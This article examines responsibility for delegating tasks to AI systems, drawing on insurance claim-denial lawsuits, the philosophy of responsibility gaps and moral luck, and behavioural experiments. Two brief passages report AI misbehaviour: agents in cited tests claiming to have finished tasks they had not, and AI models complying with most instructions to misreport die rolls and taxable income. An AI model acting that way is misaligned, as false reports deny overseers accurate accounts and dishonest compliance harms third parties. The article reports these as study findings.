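# Responsibility for the Decision to Delegate a Task to an AI System

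## What is being judged when someone hands a task to an AI system?

Delegating a task to an AI system means giving it the task and the authority to carry out all or part of it. When a delegated task goes wrong, people usually ask what the system did. They can also ask whether anyone should have handed the task over at all, to that system and on those terms. This second question is about a human choice, which moral philosophy, law and engineering each have ways of judging.

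Suppose a health insurer lets an AI system decide claims. A woman claims for an ultrasound scan that her policy covers, the system refuses, nobody at the insurer looks at the file, and she pays the bill herself. The refusal was plainly wrong, but at least five faults could lie behind it:

- The system erred. It handles claims like hers well and got this one wrong.
- The task did not suit it. Her need for the scan was clear only from her doctor's notes, and the system works from billing codes.
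- The insurer chose the wrong system, say one that its developer had built for dental claims.
- The insurer gave it too much authority. It was good enough to approve simple claims and sort the rest, but the insurer also let it refuse.
- The insurer arranged no checking. No doctor sampled the refusals.

The system's own error is the only fault of execution. The other four are faults in the delegation, and any of them could be present even if the system did exactly what its developer built it to do. A single wrong refusal is seldom enough to identify the fault that produced it, so one has to look at what the insurer tested beforehand and what it let the system do unsupervised.

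The distinction mattered in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in a suit against the insurer Cigna. Six policyholders complained about refused claims and about PxDx, a program that matches the procedure on a claim against the diagnosis. PxDx is far simpler than a present-day AI model, but it raises the same issue. The court dismissed the complaint that Cigna had wrongly refused benefits, because the policyholders had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It let three of them pursue a complaint about the delegation itself. The policyholders said Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not read this promise as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical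 director pushes the button".

The other three policyholders had standing to contest the refusals but not the use of the program, because the evidence was that PxDx had never processed their claims. The court was testing whether the complaint, if true, stated a legal claim, so its ruling does not establish that Cigna did wrong. The case is still far from trial. In August 2026 the two sides' lawyers proposed a timetable, in Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), under which they would still be arguing in March 2027 over whether the suit can proceed as a class action.

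### Good choices, bad outcomes

Since delegation and execution can each be good or bad, there are four combinations.

| | The system decides the claim correctly | The system wrongly refuses the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound delegation:** the insurer tested the system on similar claims, limited its authority and arranged checks | The claimant gets her money, and nobody has cause to complain. | The insurer took reasonable care, and the claimant is still out of pocket. |
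| **Unsound delegation:** the insurer switched on an untested system with full power to refuse | The claimant gets her money by luck. | The claimant is out of pocket, and reasonable care might have prevented it. |

The outcome is a poor guide to whether an insurer chose well in delegating claims to an AI system. It is fairer to judge the choice by what the insurer knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, at the time. Using an untested system is reckless even if it gets its first month of claims right, just as driving drunk is reckless even if the driver arrives safely. A careful choice can still lead to errors, because a system that passes every reasonable test will get some claims wrong. The standard has to include what the insurer could have found out, since otherwise an insurer could protect itself by never testing anything.

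The insurer also decides again each month that it leaves the system running, each time with more information. The families of two deceased patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, recounts their allegation that the company knew that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% is not the tool's error rate, although people often quote it as one. But a company that saw such a figure would have good reason to reconsider what it had delegated, whatever it had reasonably believed at the start.

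When people blame an insurer for a refusal that no employee made, they are often tracing, which means basing responsibility for a later event on an earlier choice that led to it.

### Who is involved

The delegator is the person or organisation that decides to hand over the task. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work or services, and the developer builds the system or the model inside it. The person affected often has no say in any of this. In the example, the insurer is both delegator and deployer, a software company might be the developer, and the claimant is the person affected. But if a hospital provides an AI tool and a doctor, on her own initiative, lets it set a patient's dose, the hospital is the deployer and the doctor is the delegator.

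One party may fill nearly all the roles. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, developed nH Predict, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, so one corporate group both built and used the tool. NaviHealth also served Humana, a rival insurer, as Potter notes. A group that builds its own tool can hardly claim not to know how it works, whereas an outside customer depends partly on what the developer discloses and partly on its own tests.

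### When an aid becomes the decider

In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), Colorado trial attorney Rick Wagner says that an AI tool assists when a person who understands its limits weighs its output and can override it. He says that it substitutes for the person when its output effectively settles the matter, even if somebody still signs. He uses this distinction to examine a defence many organisations would give, that they have delegated nothing because the AI system only advises and a person decides.

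The change from advice to delegation rarely requires anyone to decide on it. Wagner imagines an insurer whose official policy describes its claims tool as advisory. The adjusters have heavy caseloads, and managers rate them on speed. If the tool flags a claim, an adjuster who wants to pay it promptly must explain in writing why the tool should be ignored, but one who accepts the flag doesn't have to write anything. The adjusters don't have time to disagree, so they routinely delay or refuse flagged claims. The insurer has then delegated the decision in practice, through staffing and incentives, despite its official policy.

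Even before modern AI, insurers in the late 1990s and early 2000s used a rule-based program called Colossus to value bodily injury claims. They described it as advisory, but Wagner reports that litigation and regulatory investigations found it often put heavy pressure on settlements, even when adjusters nominally reviewed them.

The policyholders suing Cigna allege an extreme version, in which its doctors refused over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported a further allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would leave roughly ten seconds for each if she did nothing else at work. Cigna calls the 1.2 seconds inaccurate in Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions,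 and says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a refusal.

In the UnitedHealth case, the alleged pressure came from management targets. Potter describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, with staff at risk of discipline if they missed it. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the two surviving claims in the suit concern the insurer's statements that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made its decisions. The company says that qualified physicians make the decisions and that the tool only helps plan recovery.

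A high rate of agreement between staff and the tool would not settle the dispute, since staff would often agree with a good tool. What happens to employees who disagree is more telling. Becker's reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluations and pay records for its care coordinators and medical directors. Those records would probably show what happened to employees who disagreed.

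### What makes a task risky to hand over

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), defines intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear and establishes trust between the parties. The insurer makes such a sequence of decisions when it chooses whether to hand claims over, to which system, with how much authority and under what checks, and it can get any one of them wrong. On authority, the paper distinguishes "atomic execution", in which the system follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which the system may break up an objective and pursue its own sub-goals.

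The definition describes delegation done well, but the part about transferring responsibility fits AI awkwardly. An insurer can readily transfer authority to a program, but it is much less clear that the insurer can transfer responsibility to something that cannot pay compensation or answer to a court.

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of tasks, among them cost and duration. Five bear most on whether the insurer should delegate.

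Criticality is how much a task matters and how bad the consequences of failure would be. It varies widely within one insurer's caseload, from wrongly refusing to pay for new spectacles, which is a nuisance, to wrongly ending payment for rehabilitation, which can leave a frail patient without care.

Uncertainty covers ambiguity in the inputs or surroundings and doubt about whether the system will succeed. It is low for a claim for a routine scan with a complete record, and high for a claim involving a rare disease with half the paperwork missing. The insurer would learn almost nothing about how the system handles the second kind of claim by testing it on routine ones.

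Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. Anyone can check in seconds whether a billing code exists, but a doctor must read the file to check whether a treatment was medically necessary, and that uses up much of the saving from delegation. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegator hand over a task only if the outcome can be precisely verified, and otherwise keep splitting the task until the pieces can be verified. The insurer could follow this rule by delegating the check on codes and policy dates while leaving medical necessity to a doctor. It should not rely on claimants to do the checking, because if the UnitedHealth plaintiffs' figure of 0.2% is right, hardly any of them appeal.

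Reversibility, the extent to which effects can be undone, is a reason to treat approvals and refusals differently. An insurer that wrongly approves a scan loses its price. If it wrongly refuses one, it can repay the money later, but by then it may be too late to treat a tumour the scan would have found. This supports letting a system approve claims on its own while sending every proposed refusal to a person with time to read it.

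Contextuality is how much background information the task requires and how sensitive that information is. If the insurer gives the system only billing codes, the system will miss what the doctor's notes would have shown, but giving it the whole medical record means a leak would expose far more private information.

These features have to be considered together. An insurer can tolerate tasks that are hard to check when mistakes are minor and easy to undo, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, low-stakes, predictable tasks may not justify elaborate precautions. Refusals of urgent treatment are critical, hard to check and sometimes irreversible, which makes them about the worst part of the insurer's work to delegate without supervision.

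### The legal ideas

When no contract covers the harm, courts judge careless delegation mainly under the law of negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would, that this breach caused the harm, and that harm of that general kind was foreseeable, even if the exact way it came about was not. To decide causation, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. If a careful doctor would have refused the same claim, the insurer's careless delegation did not cause the loss. Because negligence requires harm, an insurer that delegates recklessly owes nothing if its system happens to decide correctly, even though its choice was as bad as that of an insurer whose system causes harm.

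Strict liability applies even when no one was careless. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for defective products, but Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that an AI system that is purely software probably falls outside the Act at present. The claimant in the example could still sue on her insurance contract. But someone without a contract might have no claim if the user had carefully chosen and checked the system that harmed them. Matthew Lavy led the drafting of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026. The Law Gazette reported that he described harm after a reasonable deployment as one of the possible "liability gaps".

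An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or be sued, and nobody can be vicariously liable for its conduct as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. Courts therefore have to look for a human being or an organisation to hold responsible, and Lavy points to the user, "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose". Whittaker suggests that a professional might be negligent by using AI inappropriately, picking an unsuitable model, skipping due diligence, or failing to test or validate the output. These are close to the faults in the insurer's delegation. The taskforce saw no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence to AI failures, though as far as it could tell, English law had not yet been applied in that way.

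## Is the person who delegates morally responsible for what the AI then does?

When an AI system causes harm, courts look for a person or an organisation to hold responsible, but some philosophers have argued that in certain cases it would be unfair to blame anyone. They call such a case a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

The argument comes mainly from two papers. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, applied it to learning machines in general, from lifts to robot pets. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons that choose their own targets. Combined, it has four premises:

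1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing.
2. When a learning system causes harm, the person using it has neither that control nor that knowledge.
3. The system's developer lacks them too.
4. The system itself cannot be responsible.

It follows that nobody is responsible.

The first premise is the standard view. Philosophers usually set two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018).

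Matthias supports the next two by comparing learning systems with ordinary machines. An ordinary machine's manual describes how it will behave, so an operator who follows the manual can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias then imagines lifts that learn a building's traffic patterns and one day leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and losing a good deal of money. The operator gave no such command. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since installation, and that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. Most of today's AI models do not keep learning in this way while in use, but Matthias also says that even after a neural network's training is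 over, people can find out what it will do only by trying it.

Sparrow argues for the fourth premise by imagining an aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered. To hold the aircraft responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, which would require that it could suffer in a way that moved them as human suffering does. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and even if they didn't, blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow also thinks that the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to answer for what they do.

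The comparison is a problem for his argument. An officer who arms children and sends them into a village does not control each shot, but most people would blame the officer for the deaths as well as for using children.

Sparrow argues that there is a responsibility gap for what such weapons do, but he still concludes that sending them to war is wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the people killed in it. Matthias avoids that conclusion because he considers it unrealistic to give up learning machines. That may be true of a whole society, but an insurer can decide not to let a system refuse scans.

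### Tracing the harm back to a choice

Matthias and Sparrow look for control and knowledge at about the time of the harm. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too impaired to avoid it. He is still responsible, because he had control over whether to get drunk and knew or should have known what might happen. In *More Trouble with Tracing*, Shabo (2014) uses the term "derivative" for responsibility that depends on something earlier in this way.

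Tracing requires that the person made the earlier choice freely and that the later harm was foreseeable, at least in kind. Nobody at the insurer controlled the refusal of the claimant's scan, but a director decided, with other options open to her, that the system could refuse claims without a doctor. An adjuster who follows the system because her manager penalises her for disagreeing has much less choice, and most of the responsibility for her refusals traces back to the manager.

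Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer may know statistically how a system will perform, for example that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best possible performance, but he dismisses such knowledge as "not a guarantee against errors of the machine". But Dan had no guarantee either way. He was responsible even though he knew only that drunk drivers are more likely to hit people.

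Statistical knowledge matters even more when a system handles many cases. Suppose the insurer's system wrongly refuses one claim in a thousand, its errors are independent of each other, and it decides 10,000 claims. The chance that it makes no wrongful refusals is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The director can therefore be practically certain that some claimants will suffer, even though she cannot know which ones.

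The analogy with Dan has a weakness, though, because driving drunk is always reckless, while delegating a task to an AI system is often reasonable. A careful, sober driver also chooses freely to drive and knows that cars kill people, but nobody blames her if a child runs out in front of her. So free choice and foresight are not enough to trace blame for a result back to an earlier choice. That choice must itself have been wrong, usually because it exposed other people to a risk that the delegator had no good reason to impose.

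Matt King, more radically, thinks that philosophers can do without tracing because recklessness or negligence fully explains the responsibility of people like Dan. Flummer reports and opposes this view in *In Defense of Tracing*. A delegator gains little whichever side is right, since both would begin by examining her decision to delegate.

### How far back the trace can go

Suppose the developer warned the insurer that the system often misses reasons given only in a doctor's notes, and the insurer let the system refuse scans anyway. Responsibility is then easy to trace back to the insurer. Even Sparrow says that when the makers of a weapon have disclosed a limitation, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle regardless. The insurer may have a defence, perhaps that its only alternative was a backlog that would have delayed everyone's scans by months. But it has to give that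 defence, and it can't excuse itself by saying that the system made the decision.

Suppose nobody warned the insurer, but a trial on a few hundred old claims would have exposed the weakness. If the director considered a trial and skipped it to save a month, she knowingly took a risk of unknown size and is to blame for that. If a trial never crossed her mind, it is harder to say whether she is to blame. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* discusses a similar case, in which a person forgets a dog in a hot car. Most people would blame the owner, even though the owner seems to have had neither awareness nor control while the dog was suffering.

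Some philosophers hold that people are to blame for a harm only if they foresaw it. They would have to excuse the director unless they could find an earlier moment when she knew better, as they often could. She probably knew when she took the job that new software needs testing, and she could have set up a routine that did not depend on her remembering. If no such moment exists, it still seems better to ask what she should have known, as negligence law does, because otherwise thoughtlessness would become an excuse.

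Tracing is hardest to apply to failures that no reasonable test would have revealed. Suppose the insurer tested the system thoroughly, but a hospital then adopted a new letter template. The system misread a harmless footer line as saying that treatment had ended, and it refused the claimant's scan. Vargas (2005) argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* that in many cases that seem suited to tracing, the person likewise could not have known at the earlier time what would follow.

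Vargas's best-known example is Jeff, a rude middle manager who lays off staff without a thought for their feelings. Jeff made himself a jerk at 15 to impress girls. He seems responsible for his cruelty, but at 15 he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day lay people off. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, revise what they say about knowledge, or admit that people are responsible less often than they suppose.

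Fischer and Tognazzini reply that although Jeff could not have predicted that he would dismiss those employees on that day, he could have predicted that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. They think responsibility requires no more foresight than that. Shabo doubts that describing the later conduct in these more general terms settles whether Jeff is responsible for it.

The reply makes blame too easy to establish when it is applied to AI. A delegator can always foresee that a system will make some mistakes, just as she can foresee that human adjusters will. If that were enough, every delegator would be to blame for every error. She is to blame only if the kind of harm she could foresee made delegating a bad choice. An insurer that delegates without testing should expect failures on unfamiliar documents, so it is to blame for the footer error even though nobody could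 have predicted the footer. An insurer that tested the system on a wide range of documents, found few errors and arranged for doctors to review a sample of the refusals has committed no earlier fault to which the error can be traced. In that case one should accept the last of Vargas's options and say that nobody is to blame.

There is a responsibility gap, but it is much narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest, and people already live with similar gaps. Matthias himself says that society bears the loss if a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm through no fault of her own. The insurer is excused only until it learns of the footer error.

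### Accepting a risk nobody can describe

A delegator may know that a system is unpredictable but have no idea how it will go wrong. Some philosophers have suggested that she can close the responsibility gap by agreeing beforehand to take responsibility for whatever happens. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous machines do in war.

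A later proposal, known as the moral gambit, adds the conditions that the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon must know it may behave in ways they cannot foresee, and must willingly accept blame if it does. Nobody can order them to accept blame, and holding a certain rank is not enough. Their institution must tell them what they need to know, including how predictable the system is and how it could fail. The proposal allows the gambit only for weapons meant not to kill, on the ground that nobody may gamble with other people's lives.

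The gambit is right that a delegator who knowingly takes an open-ended risk cannot complain of unfair surprise when things go wrong. But whether people are blameworthy does not depend on whether they accept blame. A mother who confesses to her son's burglary may go to prison for it, but she is still innocent. An officer who deployed an unpredictable weapon while declining all responsibility for it would be worse than one who accepted responsibility. The moral question is whether the risk was worth imposing on the people who would bear it, who usually have not agreed to it.

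A promise to take responsibility can create other duties, such as to investigate, explain and compensate, if someone enforces the promise. Armed forces have a poor record of enforcing such promises. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called the strike a tragic mistake and punished none of the personnel involved.

### Is there a distinctive gap at all?

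Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes writers who doubt that a responsibility gap exists from those who accept it calmly and those who think it a serious concern. Among the doubters, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the premise that commanders lack control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The best reply is that an officer may control whether a weapon inflicts harm without controlling whom it harms, and in war the difference between a soldier and a civilian is crucial. That reply has some force against blaming the officer for choosing a particular victim, but little against blaming her for using a weapon that she had no reason to think could tell soldiers from civilians.

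Daniel Tigard, another philosopher who denies that technology creates a gap, points out that people hold each other responsible by demanding explanations and judging character as well as by blaming and punishing. He thinks these practices are flexible enough to cover new technology. A defender of the gap can answer that Matthias and Sparrow were worried about deserved blame, which the other practices do not supply. If no one deserves blame for the footer error, explaining it may be valuable to the claimant but does not make anyone blameworthy.

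Other writers accept that there is a problem and divide it into four gaps. A culpability gap arises when no one deserves blame. A moral accountability gap arises when the people involved cannot explain to each other what happened and why, and a public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens. An active responsibility gap arises when those who build or use a system do not recognise, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm. The division is useful because the remedies differ. For example, if an insurer's staff cannot say why the system refused a scan, punishing the director would not solve that accountability problem, even if everyone agrees that she is to blame.

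One objection is that most of these gaps are old. People struggled to understand large bureaucracies long before AI, and "gap" is too lenient a term for an insurer's failure to keep records or train its staff. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) has a related worry about armies. He thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use AI systems as a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgement. Belief in a wide responsibility gap gives a commander such a pretext.

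### The same choice with different luck

Ruth and Helen are claims directors at rival insurers. On the same morning, they switch on the same untested system and give it full power to refuse claims. Within a month, Ruth's system refuses a claim for an urgent scan, and the patient's tumour grows until doctors can no longer treat it. Helen's system would have refused such a claim too, but it never received one.

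Philosophers discuss such pairs as cases of moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made a standard topic in the 1970s. Nagel began from the attractive principle that people should not be judged for what they could not control. Ruth and Helen had equal control and made the same choice, so on this principle they deserve equal blame. Yet almost everyone, probably including Ruth herself, would judge Ruth more harshly. Nagel thought that neither the principle nor this harsher judgment could simply be dismissed. Applying the principle consistently would mean excusing much more than results, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face.

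Andrew Khoury, whose view Flummer also discusses, sides firmly with the principle and argues that people are never responsible for the consequences of their actions. On that view, Ruth is to blame only for switching the system on. Even without accepting this, one can think that an employer or a regulator should treat the two directors' choices alike, because if only Ruth faces criticism, Helen has no reason to test her system before an urgent claim arrives. The tumour does change what Ruth owes, because unlike Helen, she has a patient to answer to and harm to repair as far as possible.

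Luck also matters less as the number of delegated cases grows. A doctor who relies on an untested system once may well harm no one, but an insurer that lets one decide 10,000 claims will almost certainly harm some claimants, and luck mostly affects which ones and how badly.

Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will try to console him, but they would think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. Williams called the appropriate feeling agent-regret. If Ruth had tested the system carefully and the footer error had still caused the patient's death, she would deserve no blame, but it would be callous of her to tell the family only that her procedures had been sound.

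### Answering for an AI agent without being at fault

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop an account of what a person owes when delegating to AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approved each message, she would lose the benefit of delegating, so most of her supervision has to come before and after the agent acts.

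Beforehand, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the events that should make it stop and consult her. Afterwards, she reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda. She might discover, for instance, that over several weeks the agent has been turning down a student's requests for supervision as low priority, though no single refusal would have looked alarming.

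The student can then demand an answer. The group leader may be able to justify the refusals by showing that the other work was more urgent. Or she may be able to excuse them by admitting that the agenda should have protected supervision but showing that she could not reasonably have realised this in time. If she can do neither, because she wrote the agenda carelessly or never read the logs, she can be blamed in the ordinary way.

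The group leader owes an answer even if she did everything right, which is why Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. David Shoemaker has objected that people cannot be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Following Kiener's earlier work, Baum and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of opportunity. The group leader may have had no chance to stop a particular message, but she did have a chance to take precautions against that type of harm. Like tracing, this reply relies on an earlier opportunity. But it establishes only a duty to explain, so it does not require an earlier fault.

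The decision to delegate is part of the same duty. Baum and colleagues say that a user should put off deploying an agent that cannot follow an agenda or that keeps no records she can realistically read. If she wrote a sound agenda and the agent failed to follow it because of a design defect, the provider is answerable. Several parties may be fully answerable for one harm, since responsibility is "not a pie" in which one person's slice leaves less for the others.

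The account also changes what luck affects. Luck partly determines whether the cases that arise are ones the group leader thought of when she wrote the agenda. She must answer either way, but luck can still affect whether she has a good answer.

Strict answerability will not satisfy anyone who, like Sparrow, wants somebody to deserve punishment for every wrongful death. It also leaves open who should pay compensation. Baum and colleagues admit that it could become mere paperwork, with people stating agendas they don't mean and keeping logs nobody reads. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so a delegator who reads only the agent's own summary may learn very little.

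Their account covers one person supervising her own agents, and they say it needs more work before it applies to an institution that delegates. At an insurer, for example, one employee may choose the system, another may set its limits and a third may read its logs, and each may have good reason to think the others are being careful.

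## Does handing a task to a machine change how people behave and how they are blamed?

While philosophers ask who deserves blame when a delegated task goes wrong, experimenters can test whom people actually blame, and whether people behave worse when they expect the blame to fall on someone or something else. Most of these experiments use small sums of money or invented stories, so they are better evidence of how people are inclined to react than of what would happen in a company or a court.

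### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls. Reporting a 1 earned one US cent and a 6 earned six cents, whatever the die had shown. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some gave the program a rule for each number, some chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, and others set a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty was much the same as in the first study.

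| Who or what reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
| A program following the participant's rule for each number | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program pursuing the goal the participant set on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing the lie. It is easier to overlook when they only turn a dial towards profit and the program determines what to report. A claims director who tells a system to cut unnecessary payments may be in a similar position.

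The 15% figure is hard to interpret, though, because only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so random choices would have produced a figure of about 14%. Some people who moved the dial a notch or two may not have thought they were asking for false reports. The drop from 95% to 75%, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected, is harder to explain in these ways because those participants had to specify the false numbers themselves.

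These two studies compare delegating a task with doing it oneself, so they cannot separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of delegating at all. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human agents and AI models. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and there was no good evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a fourth study, people earned money that was subject to a tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but real difference.

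The human and AI agents differed far more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. When asked to cheat fully on the die rolls, three of the four models usually stayed honest only if the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would refuse. Whatever the percentages, a dishonest delegator who uses people has to find some who are willing to cheat for her, and a system that obeys removes that obstacle.

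A person delegating a task can also choose a dishonest agent instead of instructing one to be dishonest. When Köbis and colleagues showed people the past reports of various agents, people preferred the dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, found that some people will put up with inconvenience to involve an AI. Their participants divided $10 with a stranger and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, though this made the experiment much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave away less than the others. Participants with a more generous disposition were more likely to use ChatGPT, which counts against the explanation that it attracted people who already planned to keep more.

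### Passing on an unfair choice

People shifted blame by delegating long before they could delegate to AI. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in groups of four with 20 points to divide. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine each to himself and the second player and one each to the other two, the receivers. He could also let the second player choose. Afterwards, one receiver could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

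A first player who chose the unfair split himself lost 4.27 points on average. If he delegated and the second player chose it, he lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. First players seem to have anticipated this, since only 17% delegated when the receivers could not punish, compared with 56% when the receivers could.

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed measuring each player's responsibility by his share of the increase in the probability of the unfair outcome. Suppose the receivers initially put the chance of an unfair split at 30%. The first player delegates, which raises the chance to 40%, and the second player then chooses the unfair split, which raises it to 100%. The first player caused 10 points of the 70-point increase, so he bears a seventh of the responsibility and the second player bears the rest. If the first player delegates to a die instead, he bears all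 the responsibility, because a die cannot be responsible for anything.

Real receivers punished first players less for an unfair split when a die chose it. First players who could delegate to a die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split lost 2.98 points if the die chose it, compared with 4.64 if they chose it themselves. Delegating to a die protected them less than delegating to a person did. But some ways of using another person do not protect the decision maker. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, found that decision makers were punished more when a spokesperson announced their unfair decision than when they announced it themselves.

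People may think of an AI system as making choices, as a person does, but fining it would be as useless as fining a die. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether delegating to a machine protects the delegator from punishment. Their 149 participants solved logic puzzles, and each then decided whether a stranger's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on an agent's. For one group the agent was another participant, and for the other it was an algorithm programmed to make errors as often as the people in the room. The strangers could then raise or lower the delegator's pay by up to €4.

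After a failure in the group that could delegate to another person, strangers gave an average of 7.29 units to people who had used their own answers and 8.26 to those who had delegated, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the machine group, they gave 8.53 units to people who had used their own answers and 12.96 to those who had delegated to the algorithm, a statistically significant difference. All of these averages are rewards, so leniency here meant a larger reward rather than a smaller penalty.

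Feier and colleagues conclude that people may escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The evidence for that comparison is thin, because they found a significant advantage to delegating in the machine group but not in the human group, which does not establish that the groups differ. The published figures imply that the advantage was about 3.5 units larger in the machine group, with a standard error of about 2.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also made little use of any such advantage, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that is also compatible with chance.

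A larger payment might change that, but another experiment also found that AI gave people no special protection from punishment. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025) let evaluators punish real people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. Evaluators were somewhat more lenient when the advice had been selfish, whether it came from an AI or a person. They held people more responsible when the advice came from an AI, but did not punish them more. The people who received advice still made the decision themselves, so this was not full delegation.

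### Choosing badly and checking badly

Someone who isn't trying to avoid blame can still delegate badly, by giving a system a task it does poorly or by accepting a poor result that she could have caught.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied the beliefs behind such choices. They had 240 people work with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. People carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next, although its accuracy was fixed at a different level for each task and a sensible user would have judged it afresh. For every ten points higher that a person rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three or four points higher.

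People also learned too slowly from what they saw. Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who treats a prior belief as if it were a number of past results. For example, she might expect 80% accuracy and give that belief the weight of eight right answers and two wrong ones. If the AI then gets five of ten answers right, she has 13 right out of 20 and should lower her estimate to 65%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would leave them at 72.5%. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy largely determined whether they relied on it, so errors in those beliefs led them to make the wrong choice about relying on it.

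The participants chose, one item at a time, whether to accept an AI's answer or act on their own. An insurer that hands over a whole class of claims has more time to think and can run tests. But a director who was impressed by a system's work on dental claims could easily overestimate its work on scans at first and be slow to correct that estimate.

Poor delegation choices can cancel the benefit of working with AI. *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems* describes earlier research by Fügener and colleagues in which people and AI working together did better than either alone, but only when the AI decided who should handle what.

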